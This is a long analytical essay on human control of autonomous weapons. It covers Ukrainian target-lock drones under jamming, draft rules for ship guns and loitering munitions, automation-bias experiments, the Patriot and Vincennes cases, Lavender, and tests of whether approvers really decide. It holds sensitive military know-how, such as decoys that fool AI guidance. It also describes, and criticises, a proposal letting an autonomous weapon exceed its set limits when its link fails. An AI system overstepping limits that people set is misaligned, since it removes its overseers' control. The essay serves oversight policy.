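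Speed is a poor reason to leave the operator out of a loitering munition's attack. If the munition has half an hour of fuel left, an operator who studies a target for two minutes uses less than 7 per cent of that time. The munition can also fly towards a radar while the operator looks, and from 5 kilometres away, at 50 metres a second, the flight takes 100 seconds. Defenders of full autonomy can reply that endurance is the wrong measure, because the enemy may switch the radar off after a minute. If that happens, the user has lost an opportunity but still has a munition in the air, whereas a ship's crew who act too late may lose the ship.

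Staffing is a more serious difficulty. Ukraine sees autonomy partly as a way for a smaller army to let one person run several systems, according to Dnes.bg's Bulgarian report *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. If each munition finds a possible target every ten minutes and each review takes two minutes, five munitions keep one operator constantly busy, and twenty need at least four operators. Stricter supervision would take far more people. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, researchers cited by Boulanin and colleagues, proposed one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer, which means 41 people for twenty munitions with one payload each. No army will staff cheap drones that way, but four operators for twenty munitions is an ordinary expense, and a government that finds it too high can launch fewer at a time.

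### What jamming has changed in Ukraine

Jamming gives the military a better argument, because it can make approval impossible at the moment of impact however many operators there are. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock". According to El HuffPost's account of the interview, *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, the operator marks the target on video, and the software keeps following it if the link fails during the last seconds. Operators often lose the signal just before impact. Causes include Russian jamming and steep dives, which can break the satellite connection of the Hornet, a strike drone that Ukraine uses. Zhluktenko says people still play a significant part in all the systems now deployed,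 especially in choosing the target.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese account, describes one such strike near the Russian-held village of Borysivka. A reconnaissance drone had detected signs of a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but jamming brought both down. A third pilot flew a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter with automatic guidance. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera image with a digital map, and the pilot locked on and handed over control. The Bumblebee lost its link completely near the ground but kept the target in view and hit the outer wall, while another drone filmed it. Nobody could tell whether the strike had hurt anyone. According to the same account, fully piloted drones remain numerous and cause most of the casualties.

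Other evidence is weaker because it comes from interested parties. The figure of more than 1,000 Bumblebee combat flights by spring 2025 comes from the maker's documents, and it does not show how often the drone lost its link or hit the right target. Ukraine's defence ministry promotes the LITAVR drone as able to identify a target and steer itself to it, and the company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module, the TFL-1, that fits several kinds of drone, but these are product descriptions. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal in its June 2025 Spiderweb attack on Russian airbases continued along planned routes, and that their warheads went off automatically on detecting a target. If so, those drones relied on limits set in advance, in a place where the planners knew that bombers were parked.

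Some reports describe weapons that find their own targets. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* sees AI selecting and recognising targets in nearly every video of long-range Ukrainian strikes on Russian supply lines, but a video of a hit cannot show who chose the target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a computing module and readable object-recognition code in the wreckage. This is good evidence that the drone could recognise objects, but by itself it does not show whether someone had marked the target first.

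With target lock, a person still approves the target but cannot veto the attack in the last few seconds. A drone flying at 25 metres a second that loses its link 500 metres from the target travels alone for 20 seconds. Somebody may walk into its path, but it is still heading for the object a person chose. A drone that flies 200 kilometres alone at 40 metres a second is out of contact for about 83 minutes. Another expert in the UNN article warns that an error on such a flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. The Ukrainian experience therefore supports an exception to the veto during the final approach, but gives much less support to letting drones search for targets and attack them without human approval.

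The enemy will also turn to defences other than jamming. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses using dummy targets to deceive AI guidance as jamming loses effect. A dummy placed beside a house instead of in an empty field may draw a strike that harms people.

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp expect a state to take people out of the loop if its survival depends on it, because machines can process more information without tiring or becoming emotional. They still want a "command path" by which a person can re-enter the loop and override the weapon, since a commander who cannot switch a weapon off cannot fairly be held responsible for it. That path is often a radio link, so the jamming that makes autonomy attractive also blocks the override. Jensen and Sharp would also punish people for unjustified overrides, though not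 for reasonable mistakes. Even so, supervisors who expect an inquiry whenever they intervene, but not when they don't, will tend not to intervene.

### Four proposals for matching the form to the situation

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not in control. They propose four elements of control:

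- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- A person acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible.
- Identifiable people are accountable for the result.

These requirements apply to each attack at the tactical level, so a general's campaign plan is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. But Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has defined a single "attack" in practical terms. A captain who switches a gun to automatic as six missiles approach has plausibly made one decision about one attack, but a captain who leaves it on for a twelve-hour watch has not. The rule about further orders does not restrain Harpy, because it never makes a second attack. Only the requirement for accurate information does, since what the crew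 know about the area goes out of date during a long search. The third requirement is also loose, because it allows another system to intervene instead of a person.

Boulanin and colleagues sort the means of control into three groups: limits on the weapon, control of the environment, and interaction between the person and the machine. Most situations need all three, and when one is weak the others must be stricter. For the gun, a narrow target profile and a warning to civil aircraft make up for the supervisor's lack of time to intervene. More than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv shoot at jet-powered drones on their final approach, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). Controlling the environment is harder around a city, because nobody can clear a suburb the way a navy can warn ships out of a stretch of sea.

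Under the same scheme, Harpy should have a short search, a restricted area and supervision wherever the link allows it. If an enemy is likely to jam the link, the users must tighten the other limits beforehand. The scheme requires a person on or even in the loop in all circumstances for weapons that target people. It sets no fixed minimum for other weapons, so an inspector would have no figure against which to check a government's claim that a narrow target profile compensates for an absent supervisor.

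Amoroso and Tamburrini rank five arrangements, from a person who selects and attacks every target to a weapon that does everything after launch. By default, they say, a person must choose the target, with or without a list of suggestions from the software. States may agree exceptions in the form of "if–then" rules that depend on the weapon's task, its surroundings and its abilities. A veto can be enough if the weapon only defends against objects. Approval of a target that the software has selected can be enough if people picked the target during planning, or if the attack takes place at sea or in a desert with no civilians present. They rule out leaving everything to the weapon unless the limits on time and area are so tight that each strike clearly follows from a person's decision.

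The ship's gun qualifies for a veto under this scheme, but Harpy does not, and its long search is a reason for more control. Even Brimstone, a British missile that can look for targets inside a box its user draws, does not qualify. Its history suggests that the default is workable. The Royal Air Force found that the original, purely autonomous version was incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and had the missile modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser. The scheme's main weakness is political, because if exceptions need international consensus, one hostile state can block an exception for the gun. A national law can avoid this by listing its own exceptions, but then each government can write a generous list.

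In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace "control" with "command". They argue that constant supervision wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on communication links that an enemy will attack. Armies already manage human subordinates by giving them a purpose, limits and a duty to report, then letting them choose the method. A commander would do the same with a machine certified for the task.

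In one fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to report back if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. Its request for guidance doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway because the overall purpose is to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

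This is sensible for an ambulance. Applied to Harpy, the same logic would let a munition that has lost its link attack a radar just outside its search area, because the overall purpose was to destroy air defences. The limit would stop applying when no person could enforce it. The proposal adds little for the gun, since a captain already gives it a task and bounds. The proposal's clear orders and reporting duties are worth keeping, but a weapon's limits should become stricter when its link fails.

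| Proposal | Gun against missiles | Harpy against radars |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | One order can cover a salvo, but probably not a whole watch | Permitted while the crew's information about the area is still good |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Permitted with strict limits on targets and airspace | Permitted with a short search, a controlled area and other safeguards |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Permitted with a veto | A person must choose the radar |
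| Hepworth and colleagues | Permitted within the captain's orders | Permitted, and may exceed its limits if the link fails |

### A sample requirement for each weapon

The two drafts below set a strict default, list the exceptions to it, and give figures for the limits. The figures are starting points that a government should adjust after trials. Neither draft permits weapons that target people.

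For a ship's gun in automatic mode:

1. The gun fires without approval only at objects on course to pass within 500 metres of the ship that are either flying below 300 metres at more than 200 metres a second, or flying at any height at more than 700 metres a second.
2. Before the navy accepts the gun, the maker runs recordings of 3,000 different flights by crewed aircraft through its software, including low and fast military flights towards a ship. The gun must select none of them.
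3. A named officer switches on automatic mode after entering every known civil and friendly aircraft within 150 kilometres on a no-fire list. A separate timer ends the mode after ten minutes unless the officer updates the list and renews the order.
4. While the mode is on, a crew member with no other duty sits at a wired switch that stops the gun within one second.
5. The ship keeps the settings, radar tracks, orders and shots on record for five years.

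The first clause alone would allow the gun to shoot down a low-flying fighter. The second requires the maker to add a way to tell the two apart, such as an identification signal. The 150 kilometres is how far an airliner flies in ten minutes at 250 metres a second.

For a loitering munition that attacks radars:

1. The munition searches only for listed types of military radar, inside an area drawn before launch, for at most 30 minutes. A timer and a position sensor that are independent of the targeting software enforce these limits.
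2. Before each attack, an operator sees video no more than five seconds old of the radar and everything within 200 metres, and approves that one radar. The approval lapses after two minutes.
3. If the link fails after approval, the munition may finish the attack only if impact is at most 20 seconds away. It breaks off if it loses the approved radar, and it may not choose another.
4. If the link fails before approval, the munition does not attack. It disarms itself and comes down at a point chosen before launch.
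5. Over open sea, the munition may attack without approval if surveillance has found only lawful targets in the search area and in a belt around it. The belt is at least as wide as the distance a ship can cover, at 15 metres a second, between the survey and the end of the search.
6. The operator handles one request for approval at a time, and the unit keeps the video, approvals and flight data for five years.

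If the survey is 15 minutes old and the search lasts another 15, the belt in the fifth clause must be 27 kilometres wide. Only the fifth clause would allow an army to use a Harpy with no camera or link. An inspector can check the third clause by cutting the link 30 seconds before impact in one trial and 10 seconds before impact in another. The munition should break off the attack in the first trial but may finish it in the second.

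## Testing whether the person really decides

If a rule requires an operator to approve each radar before a loitering munition attacks it, the operator can comply by pressing the button every time. The rule can therefore put a person in the loop without making that person decide. To judge the rule, an inspector has to find out what the operator does when the system proposes the wrong target.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) sets out three conditions for effective supervision by a person on the loop: continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a permanent radio link or a switch within reach. The ICRC calls such supervision "not a panacea". A supervisor who meets all three conditions may still trust the machine too much, or come to feel that the machine is responsible for the attack. A drafter should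 therefore add a fourth condition, that the person is ready to disagree with the machine.

Each condition depends on the others. A means of intervening is dangerous without awareness. For example, a pilot who switches off the autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing can cause a crash. Readiness to disagree is also dangerous if the person has misunderstood what is happening. Two well-known accidents show these different failures.

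### Patriot and the Vincennes

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its maker, Raytheon, has described it as having "automated operations" with "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. When Patriot operates automatically, its crew are on the loop, meaning that they supervise the system and can override it.

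During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. In nine, they successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and in the other two they destroyed friendly aircraft. In March the system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In April it misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. Two mistakes in 11 engagements is an alarming proportion, but the count excludes friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone.

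Several things had gone wrong before anyone had to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" system, which answers coded radio queries, had failed. The Register (2004) reports that a British minister also blamed an inexperienced American crew who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), a US Army briefing found that the army had taught Patriot control officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

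SpaceNews reports that a Pentagon advisory panel later concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have been more involved in choosing targets. The general who asked the Army Research Laboratory to review the accidents was worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Trust was probably only part of the problem. The crews could override the system, but they had poor information and little time, so even a sceptical operator would have had little evidence for disagreeing with it.

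The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, made the opposite kind of mistake. On 3 July 1988 they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The US Navy's inquiry suggests that the crew misread their data rather than knowingly overruling a computer. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing along a civil air route, but crew members reported that it was descending, and one of them associated it with a military transponder code. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had only minutes to decide.

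The *Vincennes* shooting would satisfy any rule that requires human approval, because the captain authorised it. A test of supervision should therefore check whether people interpret accurate information correctly, as well as whether they catch the machine's mistakes.

### What experiments have found

In a 1999 psychology study of automation bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid did worse overall than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag (errors of omission) and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). Mary Cummings, an engineer and former navy pilot, applied this work to military command systems in 2004. She argued against high levels of automation where decisions are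 urgent, conditions keep changing and the software cannot be perfectly reliable.

These early studies are still useful for distinguishing the two kinds of error, but they provide little evidence of how often a trained officer with modern software would make either one.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, were told it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in it and 16 per cent for those with the most.

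This could mean that a short introduction to AI makes operators more trusting before longer training makes them more careful, but the study compared different people and did not train anyone. Switching was also not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The researchers estimate, using a statistical model, that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent.

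Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups refused correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful, because the 45 per cent seems to include people who were already right and had nothing to change. The researchers counted people who kept their first answer as having refused the advice. They say they included only trials where the advice contradicted the first answer, but they counted 516 trials, which is close to the expected total for all trials with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, that total would be about 519.

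The lower rate of automation bias among the cadets is more convincing, but military training may not explain it. The cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, about what they would have got by guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this difference but may not fully remove its effect. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

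The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers told them the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was supposedly an AI or a person. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate, but a maker who exaggerates how thoroughly its system was tested could make trained people less careful.

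A harder task produced much worse results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 participants a series of images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent.

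The two experiments differ in many ways, but much of the gap between their results may come from whether participants could check the advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare it with visible features of the plane, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a doubtful memory. Those who gave in to the robot had also been less confident to begin with. An approver who sees a blurred image and a confidence score is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. The remedy is to give approvers evidence they can check, which a general warning about automation bias does not provide.

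Soldiers may also defer to people. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then had to choose whether to sacrifice soldiers or civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. When the advisers recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because the researchers kept asking.

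These studies do not directly measure how often an experienced targeting officer approves a wrong strike. The military subjects were cadets, the aircraft task tested for errors of commission but not omission, and no one reviewed hundreds of proposals while tired and under attack. The evidence supports testing each unit with its own software, but it is not enough to assume a standard error rate for soldiers.

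### Target approval at high volume

The best-known claims about rushed approval concern Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They also said they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

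The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They say the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

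Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the approval logs. If the officers' account is right, what the check covered matters as much as how long it took. Confirming that a target is male would not reveal that the software had confused one man with another. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made much of the decision when they set the confidence threshold, and an inspector who timed only the final approvals would miss that part.

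The same concern arose on a larger scale with the American strikes on Iran in 2026, when a chatbot reportedly helped identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Kahn and colleagues, who cite Bloomberg, US Central Command also reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders now reached them in minutes. These reports establish that AI helped people find targets and move information, but not how many people approved the targets, how long they took or how many proposals they refused.

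One strike hit a school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Bloomberg's article, carried by NDTV, does not say whether AI helped choose the target. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help people notice mistakes, for example by checking targets against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

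At the reported pace of 1,000 targets a day, one person approving them all would have about 86 seconds for each, without sleeping or taking a break. Ten people working in parallel would have about 14 minutes per target, but keeping ten on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 30 people. Requiring two of the ten to approve each target would halve the time per target to about 7 minutes.

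*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in high-risk fields, expresses the limit as a formula:

number of proposals × time needed for each ≤ total reviewing time available

If a proper check takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. If each reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the army needs at least 84 reviewers to finish in one day. If it has only ten, it must propose fewer targets, accept weaker checks or wait.

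The calculation does not show that anyone in the Iran war had only 86 seconds. Analysts may have studied fixed sites, such as bases and radars, for months before the war, leaving only a quick final check. But the average can also be too reassuring, because proposals arrive in bursts. An approver with a quiet morning may face 40 in an hour that evening.

Software also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

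### Four measures, and how each can mislead

An inspector can assess human approval by checking how long the approver spent on each decision, what share of proposals they rejected, how many planted errors they caught and what information they saw. Any one of these measures can be misleading.

The average time per decision can hide very quick approvals. If an officer approves 90 targets in ten seconds each and studies another ten for 20 minutes each, the average is just over two minutes. The inspector should therefore look at the median and the fastest approvals. Even these times don't reliably show how carefully the officer considered a target, because the officer may have left the file open while answering the telephone, or approved a target quickly after studying it carefully the day before.

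If a unit never rejects a proposal, there should be a good explanation, but a rejection rate that looks healthy is only weak evidence that the approver really decides. The table shows four hypothetical approvers who each receive 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong.

| Approver | Total rejected | Wrong proposals caught | Sound proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
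| Rejects 5 per cent at random | 50 | About 2 or 3 | About 47 or 48 |
| Checks carefully | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Rejects everything | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The random and careful approvers have the same rejection rate, so a quota for rejections would not distinguish them. The number of errors a unit reports can also mislead. If the careful approver gets tired and catches only 20 wrong proposals, the number getting through will triple from 10 to 30. But the unit will record half as many errors as before, and may think the software has improved.

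Planting proposals known to be wrong and counting how many the approver rejects gives the most direct evidence of whether the approver disagrees when they should. The software must withdraw the planted proposals before they can reach a weapon. The inspector also has to count how many sound proposals the approver rejects, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

The planted errors must be realistic and rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written drafts, warns that planted mistakes can overstate how well reviewers detect natural ones. It also cites a 2005 experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. An approver who catches most planted errors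 in a short exam full of them may therefore do much worse on an ordinary shift.

Small tests are also unreliable. If a unit catches 18 of 20 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to 82 to 95 per cent.

**Information seen.** The inspector needs a recording of what was on the approver's screen, because an approver can spend ten minutes studying a display that leaves out the crucial fact. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that AI agents built on language models make this problem worse because they can decide which sensors to consult, which reports to trust and how to reconcile them. In one of her examples, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol describes a small convoy and an intercepted message gives another number. If the agent resolves the discrepancy itself, the approver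 may never learn that the sources disagreed.

Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use some of these agents for lethal decisions under current or foreseeable conditions. She bases this on argument rather than experiment, and acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have gone in using such agents. Testers can check for the problem by showing the recorded screen to experienced analysts who have plenty of time. If the analysts cannot find the planted error either, the fault lies with the information rather than the approver. The recording can show that someone opened a file, but not that they read it.

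Supervisors on the loop need a different exercise, because they typically fail by not noticing something. For a ship's gun, the navy can disable firing and feed false tracks into the crew's display, some without an alarm. The inspector then measures how long the crew takes to order a stop after the first visible sign of a mistake. If the gun would have fired before the order, the crew's veto gives no protection in that situation, however alert they were.

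### A sample test for approving targets

A government could attach the following test to a rule that a person must approve targets proposed by software. The figures are starting points:

1. Before a unit uses the system, and every six months afterwards, its approvers work through 5,000 recorded proposals at the highest rate the unit expects in war. An outside team has made 100 of them wrong, using mistakes from past operations.
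2. The unit must catch at least 90 of the wrong proposals and refuse no more than 245 of the 4,900 sound ones.
3. The screen shows the evidence first. It shows the software's recommendation only after the approver has recorded a judgement.
4. In real operations, the system logs the time spent on each proposal and everything the approver saw. Every month an outside officer re-examines 100 approvals chosen at random and the 20 fastest.
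5. A unit that fails must reduce the number of proposals per approver and pass again before it resumes.

At five minutes per proposal, the exercise takes about 417 hours, or roughly a working week for ten people. Repeating the exercise matters because people's habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk-scoring tool and later drifted back towards their old behaviour.

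The same work recommends getting an independent judgement first, limiting workload and auditing a sample of agreements. Getting the judgement first will help less than one might hope. Participants in both the aircraft and robot experiments gave their own answer before hearing the advice, and Holbrook's participants still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. But recording the first answer lets an auditor see when someone changed their mind because of the software.

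### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He argued that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies give officials a reason to adopt faulty or controversial software because a person is supposedly there to correct it. That person may also take the blame when something goes wrong.

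Applied to weapons, the argument is that having an officer approve each strike may lead a government to buy targeting software it would otherwise have rejected. If the officer can't detect the software's mistakes, the approval rule has made the purchase easier without making the attacks safer. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and would give the public a chance to review both.

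Supporters of oversight can reply that poor supervision often has causes that governments can correct, such as excessive workload or missing information. Removing the approval requirement might not stop an army from using the software, and it would take away the occasional refusal that saves lives. An imperfect check may be worth having if the army doesn't use it as an excuse to accept worse software or attack more targets.

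This reply defends approval as an additional safeguard, but it does not answer Green's objection to using that approval as a reason to buy the software. A drafter can meet that objection by requiring the software to pass a separate accuracy test, with no credit for human correction. The unit would also have to pass the approval test. If the unit failed, the government would have to treat the system as having nobody in the loop, even if an officer still pressed the button.

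Public review is harder to arrange for weapons than for the civilian systems Green studied. An army could publish the share of planted errors its units catch without revealing how it finds targets, but an enemy could infer from a low figure that decoys were likely to work. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could see the full results instead.

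## Working out who the people in the loop are

An operator can catch every planted error in a test and still not know why a target is on the list. By the time the operator sees a proposed target, other people have decided what to look for, which intelligence to believe and how much civilian harm to accept. To judge whether people control a weapon, an inspector needs to know who these people are and what each of them could have stopped.

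### A strike seen from the cockpit

In the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who discussed targeting with more than 50 practitioners, describes a routine air strike. An F-16 pilot has orders to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended weapons, the weather forecast and an estimate of civilian harm. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target.

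The pilot flies to within bombing range of the compound. Because of the cloud, the pilot will probably not see the target or anyone near it. The bomb's computer suggests when to release, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates. Afterwards the pilot may be able to report only that the bombs hit. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law, and on an urgent mission may not even know what kind of target it is.

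This pilot is in the loop, but comes close to pressing "fire" on a computer's cue, which Roff and Moyes do not count as control. Ekelhof (2019) argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that it is a mistake to look for control in the cockpit alone, because many people share control at different stages. She would ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions.

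When people in an air force share control of a strike, each can assume that somebody else has checked the target. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five satellite-guided bombs, killing three people. The bombs hit the location the crew had aimed at, but it was the wrong one. CIA officers had meant to nominate a Yugoslav arms-procurement office but had worked out its location incorrectly, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six.

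No test of the bomber's crew would have caught that error. A rule for such strikes should specify who verifies the location and give anyone who doubts the location a way to halt the attack.

### The people who shape an attack

The table describes typical positions, which vary between countries and weapons.

| Person | Can see | Can change | Can refuse | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leader | Briefings and summaries | War aims, rules of engagement, budgets | Any operation | The war, mainly to voters and parliament |
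| Commander | Proposed targets, staff advice, sensor pictures | Targets, areas, timing, accepted civilian harm | Any attack under their command | Their orders, and crimes by subordinates that they should have stopped |
| Intelligence analyst | Raw reports and the gaps in them | The target's description and the stated confidence | Can decline to nominate a target | Accuracy, mostly through internal discipline |
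| Legal adviser | The file that the staff supply | The advice and any conditions | Can object, but the commander decides | The quality of the advice |
| Operator | A screen, shortly before the attack | Timing, aim, sometimes an abort | Can decline to fire, at the risk of punishment | The attack, even under orders if they are plainly criminal |
| Engineer | Code, test results and known faults | What the weapon detects and how it fails | Can withhold approval of a design, or resign | The work, mostly to an employer |
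| Data labeller | Separate images, often without context | Which examples the software learns as targets | Can skip a task or quit | Usually nothing beyond the task |
| Supplier | Design and tests, seldom the operations | What it sells and on what terms | Can decline a contract | The contract, and compliance with export law |

The people who know the most are often not the ones who can refuse an attack. An analyst may know that a report rests on a single unreliable informant, while the commander sees only "high confidence". The people who label training images know even less about the consequences of their work. In 2019 The Intercept reported that gig workers had labelled images for Google's part of the Pentagon's Project Maven without knowing what the images were for. If a labeller repeatedly marks ambulances as army trucks, the software will make the same mistake for every later user.

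In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) argues that the term "loop" sets no minimum standard for the human's role and draws attention away from earlier decisions and the people who made them. He wants the Pentagon to drop the term and require meaningful human control at several stages of development and use. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* makes a similar case with an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants. It raises questions about the designers' control and about the planner who allowed the weapon into the area. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator a "latecomer".

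This wider view also has a risk, because an army could point to its engineers and planners to excuse an operator who decides nothing. Engineers can make sure that a gun ignores airliners, which look much the same every year, but they cannot know whether a particular school will have children in it on a given day. A drafter should assign each check to someone who will have the necessary information when the check matters.

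### Blame without the power to act

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers by shifting blame to the nearest operator.

In a civilian example from March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the manufacturer's emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

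Vasquez was at fault, because she could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. But Uber had chosen the software, the braking arrangement and the crew. Prosecutors found no basis to charge the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

A targeting officer could end up in the same position. Suppose the officer has to approve a target every 86 seconds, using a display that omits a disagreement between two sources. If a strike hits the wrong house, the log will show the officer's name beside the approval. Unlike Sparrow's responsibility gap, where there is nobody to blame, a crumple zone puts the blame on someone who could have done little to prevent the harm. Before holding the approver responsible, an investigator should establish whether they had the information, time and authority to refuse. If they lacked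 any of these, the investigator should look at whoever designed the display or set the workload.

### Power in the hands of the wrong person

The opposite fault is a person who has real power over the attack and uses it badly. Critics of approval rules can argue as follows:

1. An approval rule prevents an unlawful attack only if the approver refuses it.
2. A cruel approver may want the attack, a reckless one may not check it, and an obedient one will approve whatever a superior orders.
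3. The rule therefore protects nobody from an attack that such a person is willing to approve.

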